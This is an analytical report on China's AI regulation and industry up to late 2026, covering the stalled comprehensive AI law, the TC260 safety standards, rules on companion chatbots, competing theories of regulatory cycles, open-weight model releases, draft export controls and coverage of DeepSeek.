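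China's cabinet, the State Council, announced in 2023 that it would work toward a comprehensive AI law, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. China still had no such law on 4 November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, had promised faster work on it the day before, and the justice minister had made a similar promise that spring. On 6 November, lawmakers ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization and passed laws on other subjects, including Antarctic activities, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

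The idea of a negative list came from a draft law that scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published in August 2023. Developers would need a permit for the activities on the list, according to Webster (2023), in *Forum*. This is milder than van Rijmenam's description of the list as a guide to forbidden areas. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that a group of experts, including government advisers, proposed a negative list again in April 2024. Both groups intended the list to be part of an AI law, so it has no legal basis until lawmakers pass one.

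**Third-party evaluation** has made some progress. Under both TC260 texts, a company can assess itself or hire an outside evaluator, and the national standard lists evaluation institutions among its intended users. But a company that assesses itself can write its own test questions and grade the answers. Under the 2024 text, at least three of its managers must sign the self-assessment report.

The written requirements on copyright are not especially lenient. TC260's 2024 text tells companies to check their training data for copyright infringement and not to use data that infringes. The national standard is less detailed but still forbids infringement. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a proposal by legal scholars including Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun, would give developers more freedom by allowing training on copyrighted works in most cases.

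In September 2026, China announced plans to refine its intellectual property rules for AI, according to China Daily's *China's IP strategy adapts to AI era* (2026). The aim was to secure ownership of software during development, a separate question from whether developers may train AI on other people's work.

Yang therefore identified the right debates, but only third-party evaluation had clearly moved forward by late 2026. The first two debates depended on a law that has taken much longer than the Interim Measures. The CAC could issue those measures with other agencies in three months, and it has kept regulating one application at a time.

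### Severe risks and human-like chatbots

Yang's main AI stories cover censorship, data, companies and regulation rather than the possibility that people could lose control of AI. Chinese regulators and companies have given that possibility more attention since he covered the TC260 draft. In September 2024, TC260 published a nonbinding AI Safety Governance Framework that lists loss of control as a long-term risk. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed nonbinding safety commitments that covered testing their models for dangerous behavior.

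In the same remarks of November 2026, Wang promised safety standards and ethical rules covering AI's whole life cycle. The plan has no published timetable. Some press reports described it as one of the most comprehensive efforts to prevent AI from escaping human control, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). Caixin's account of Wang's remarks doesn't mention AI escaping control, so that emphasis may have come from the reporters.

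China moved faster on chatbots that imitate human companions. Some users have had relationships with AI partners for months or even years, as the University of Cologne blog describes, and some have spent a lot of money on them. The measures of 10 April 2026 treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. The earlier TC260 texts addressed it only indirectly, through general language about harm to mental health and rules that let parents limit children's use. Under the new measures, a companion chatbot can pose a risk to an adult even if all its answers are politically acceptable and factually correct.

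## What experts and companies told him, and what happened next

Rules and standards rarely show why regulators make particular demands of AI companies. Yang asked Angela Huyue Zhang about the regulators' reasons in April 2024, a few weeks after TC260 issued its final safety requirements.

### Why China was sparing AI companies

Zhang's argument starts from a pattern in how China treats its technology industry. The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*, which summarizes her views, describes three phases. Regulators leave companies alone while they grow, suddenly become strict, and later relax again. Alibaba and Tencent, for example, could expand until regulators imposed antitrust penalties on them in 2020.

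Zhang thought AI was still in the first phase because the state depended on it. The government makes AI policy, but it also invests in the companies, supplies them with research and buys their products. Local governments give successful companies political protection. Zhang also saw a conflict between internet regulators, who wanted to stop politically harmful content, and agencies that wanted to raise China's technological capabilities. The second group was winning, so the rules were strict about speech and vague about most other harms. In *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*, Zhang had already suggested that Chinese companies might have an advantage over American and European ones, which faced more regulation and lawsuits.

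She expected the leniency to end if somebody misused AI on a scale that threatened social stability. Waiting for such a shock is risky, according to a new University of Cologne paper by Angela Huyue Zhang, because it may be too late to undo the harm by the time top policymakers notice it.

### Testing her account

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), the Carnegie study that divides Chinese AI policy into four periods, supports Zhang's view that policy went from loose to strict to loose, but explains the changes differently. According to Singer and Sheehan, Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosen it when they feel weak. In 2021 the economy grew 8.4% and Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, so the government felt secure enough to fine Alibaba $2.8 billion. By the end of 2022,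 ChatGPT had shown that Chinese AI was behind, and growth had fallen to 3.1%.

The two explanations largely agree for 2024. Zhang's claim that the development agencies had the upper hand also fits the order of signatures on the Interim Measures. The state planning agency signed second of seven, after the CAC, and Singer and Sheehan note that the order partly reflects each agency's influence.

Zhang expected a scandal to end a loose phase of regulation, while Singer and Sheehan's theory is that success ends it. DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025 was a success without a scandal, and some controls tightened afterward. Provincial officials reportedly began screening investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's leaders, and some of its staff reportedly had to hand in their passports. New rules also required labels on AI-generated content from September 2025.

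This was far milder than the earlier crackdown. Singer and Sheehan point to the weak economy and to venture funding for Chinese AI startups, which fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier. They also suggest that chatbots worry the party less than social media because a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Tiananmen doesn't spread the way a viral post does. A weakness of their theory is that it can explain either more control or less when confidence is high and growth is low.

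A car accident slightly supports Zhang's view. *Move fast, but obey the rules*, a New York Times story reprinted by The Star, reports that three university students died in a crash in March 2025 while using the assisted-driving mode of a Xiaomi car, and that regulators then slowed approvals for autonomous driving. The accident did not lead to a wider crackdown on AI.

Her description of the rules as vague is less accurate now. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao describes a shift by July 2026 toward detailed, risk-based requirements, with new documents on AI ethics, AI agents and human-like chatbots. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that some major platforms suspended role-playing chatbots while they reviewed the requirements. So far the rules have changed one application at a time, without the sudden turn that Zhang's three phases would suggest.

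When the AI company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors that it had to comply with at least half a dozen sets of AI rules and that any failure "may expose us to significant legal, financial and operational consequences," according to The Star's reprint. This is evidence of a real burden, but companies selling shares have good reason to list every risk, since investors may sue over one they weren't told about. The warning also doesn't show that regulators had punished Zhipu, which had helped draft TC260's 2024 requirements.

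Whether Chinese rules are laxer than Western ones depends on the harm. Singer told the Times that Alibaba and OpenAI face quite different legal requirements for testing before release. China's rules focus on information control and data protection, while a new California law requires companies to plan for AI that escapes human control or kills many people. Zhang had made an exception for speech, so Zhipu's complaint about having to block illegal information doesn't contradict her.

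### Why companies gave their models away

In July 2024, six months before DeepSeek drew wide attention to the question, Yang devoted an issue of China Report to why Chinese companies were releasing open-weight models. Other reporters were also asking. That summer, a dozen technologists and researchers at Chinese companies told The New York Times that open-source technology was a key reason for China's rapid progress, according to The Decoder's *China's AI models soar with help from US open-source technology*. They also saw it as a chance for China to take the lead. Chinese developers had already benefited from Meta's open-weight Llama models.

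DeepSeek could afford to give its models away because the hedge fund High-Flyer paid for everything, so it had no outside investors asking for revenue. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of an interview with chief executive Liang Wenfeng, explains that the company had committed to releasing all its models openly and was concentrating on basic technology rather than products. Open release later also appealed to companies short of chips, because other firms can run an open model on their own computers. Scientific American describes this as unlocking computing capacity that somebody else has paid for. Moonshot could use that capacity, since it ran short of its own after unveiling Kimi K3.

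The strategy won users quickly. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models' share of that traffic rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in late 2025. The figure covers only OpenRouter, so it leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, though Takshashila calls it a global share.

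The lead in downloads is much narrower. According to Up to Speed's *China's open-source bet*, a study by MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of downloads by August 2025 and American models for 15.86%. These figures don't show whether anyone used the models after downloading them. *China's open-source bet* also reports that Singapore and Malaysia chose Chinese models for national AI projects.

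Neither figure measures what businesses spend. If Chinese models handled 30% of all tokens at a quarter of the American price, they would bring in only about 10% of the revenue. Low prices are a large part of their appeal, so their share of revenue is probably well below their share of use.

Chinese models are also close to the best American ones. In July 2026, Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* put them at 90% of an American model's capabilities, though that percentage is hard to interpret because capability has no agreed unit. Among open-weight models, the Chinese ones outperform those from Meta, Google and Nvidia on tests of coding, AI agents and general intelligence, according to the Takshashila Institution.

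### The export controls of October 2026

By 2026, open release was no longer a decision for the companies alone. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. They belong to a draft revision of its export catalog that adds 40 technologies in all, 14 of them to a list of banned exports and 26 to a list of restricted ones, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The effect on an AI company depends on how its technology would reach people abroad:

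| What goes abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Access through an app, a website or an API | No export control |
| Technology already public through an open release or a paper | No export control |
| Other open-source exports of restricted technology | License needed, with a simpler procedure |
| A restricted model running in a Chinese company's own overseas data center | License needed, with a simpler procedure |
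| Core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data | Banned |

The commerce ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely. It said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers on the day of the announcement, before the public consultation had produced any answers. On 22 October, an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

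The draft therefore still allows open release but gives the government a way to stop it. Catherine Thorbecke makes much the same point in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). The government can't recall weights that people abroad have already downloaded, so it can only restrict future models. By July, officials had reportedly talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced ones.

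That same month, Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing in a speech, and some observers took it as a firm commitment to open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and concluded that the government hadn't yet decided how to balance the two. The October draft fits his reading. It also fits Singer and Sheehan's theory, because Chinese leaders sought more control while Chinese models were doing well.

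### Explaining DeepSeek to Americans

Yang was a guest on American programs in early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was upsetting the stock market. The programs' summaries differ in how much they present as fact. Slate accepts DeepSeek's savings as fact, then asks whether Silicon Valley and Washington were right to panic. KCRW's *The Chinese AI startup disrupting the tech industry* attributes the efficiency claim to DeepSeek but says outright that the company's rise improves China's position in the AI race. ABC News presents the subject as market disruption. None of the summaries quotes Yang, so their claims and tone come from the producers.

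DeepSeek grew out of an established hedge fund and was not the garage startup that some coverage suggested. Liang founded the fund, High-Flyer, in 2015 and DeepSeek in July 2023, according to ChinaTalk. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025), whose headline calls the company a former hobby, reports that he was already buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021. High-Flyer's last reported valuation was $8 billion. DeepSeek did hire unusually young people, though, favoring candidates born around 1998 with at most five years' experience.

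Part of DeepSeek's cost saving comes from the design of V3, the model on which it built R1. V3 contains many smaller networks called experts, and a routing program sends each token to only a few of them. The computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich, citing DeepSeek's papers, told Congress that V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, or about 5.5%. Anyone can confirm this from the published weights.

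The price is harder to check. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives 2.788 million hours of chip time, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. It is a reasonable estimate of the cost of one successful run, but a poor guide to the cost of building a company like DeepSeek. Fortune (2025) reported that several influential people warned against taking the company's claims at face value.

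DeepSeek published R1's weights, and Microsoft soon offered the model on its own cloud service. One of the two worries Sheehan described to NPR (2025) was that Americans' data might go to China and reach the Communist Party. That worry applies to people who use DeepSeek's app. A company that runs the weights on its own machines doesn't have to send DeepSeek any data, although it still gets the political bias from the model's training.

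Sheehan also worried about the race between the United States and China, and later events have largely justified that worry. Chinese companies have stayed close to the leading American ones with far less computing power. Investors' fear that cheap models would make huge spending on chips unnecessary was less sound. It was partly why Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, wiping out $589 billion, as Fortune (2025) reported. But by July 2025 a chip shortage was a possible reason for delays to DeepSeek's next model, according to Singer and Sheehan, and AsiaOne's report credits American chip controls with helping to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead.

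### How far to trust an interview

Some of this information could only have come from people. A reporter can't learn why a company published a model's weights by examining them, or which agencies fought over a draft standard by reading it. American readers in particular see little of how people in the Chinese technology industry think about such questions, as Columbia Journalism Review noted when it interviewed Viola Zhou, a reporter who covers the industry. Experts can also point a reporter to evidence that others have missed, as Sheehan did when he told Yang about the TC260 draft.

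People at the most important companies often won't talk. Liang had given only two media interviews by January 2025, both to the Chinese outlet Waves, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters story republished by Fidelity. DeepSeek didn't respond when Reuters asked for another. Much of what foreigners believed about his motives came from those two interviews. Employees who must surrender their passports because they may know state secrets are unlikely to say more.

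Those who do talk may have something to gain. A founder who praises open source may be entirely sincere, but he is also attracting developers and recruits. His later behavior is a better test of his commitment than the interview. DeepSeek's registration for open release in October 2026 suggests that Liang's commitment to openness lasted at least until then.

Reporters also tend to call the same experts. Sheehan helped Yang with the TC260 story, explained DeepSeek on NPR and co-wrote the study that offers the main alternative to Zhang's theory. His co-author, Singer, commented on Chinese regulation in the Times story about Zhipu, and so did Webster. When several articles about Chinese AI agree, their reporters may have relied on the same few people.
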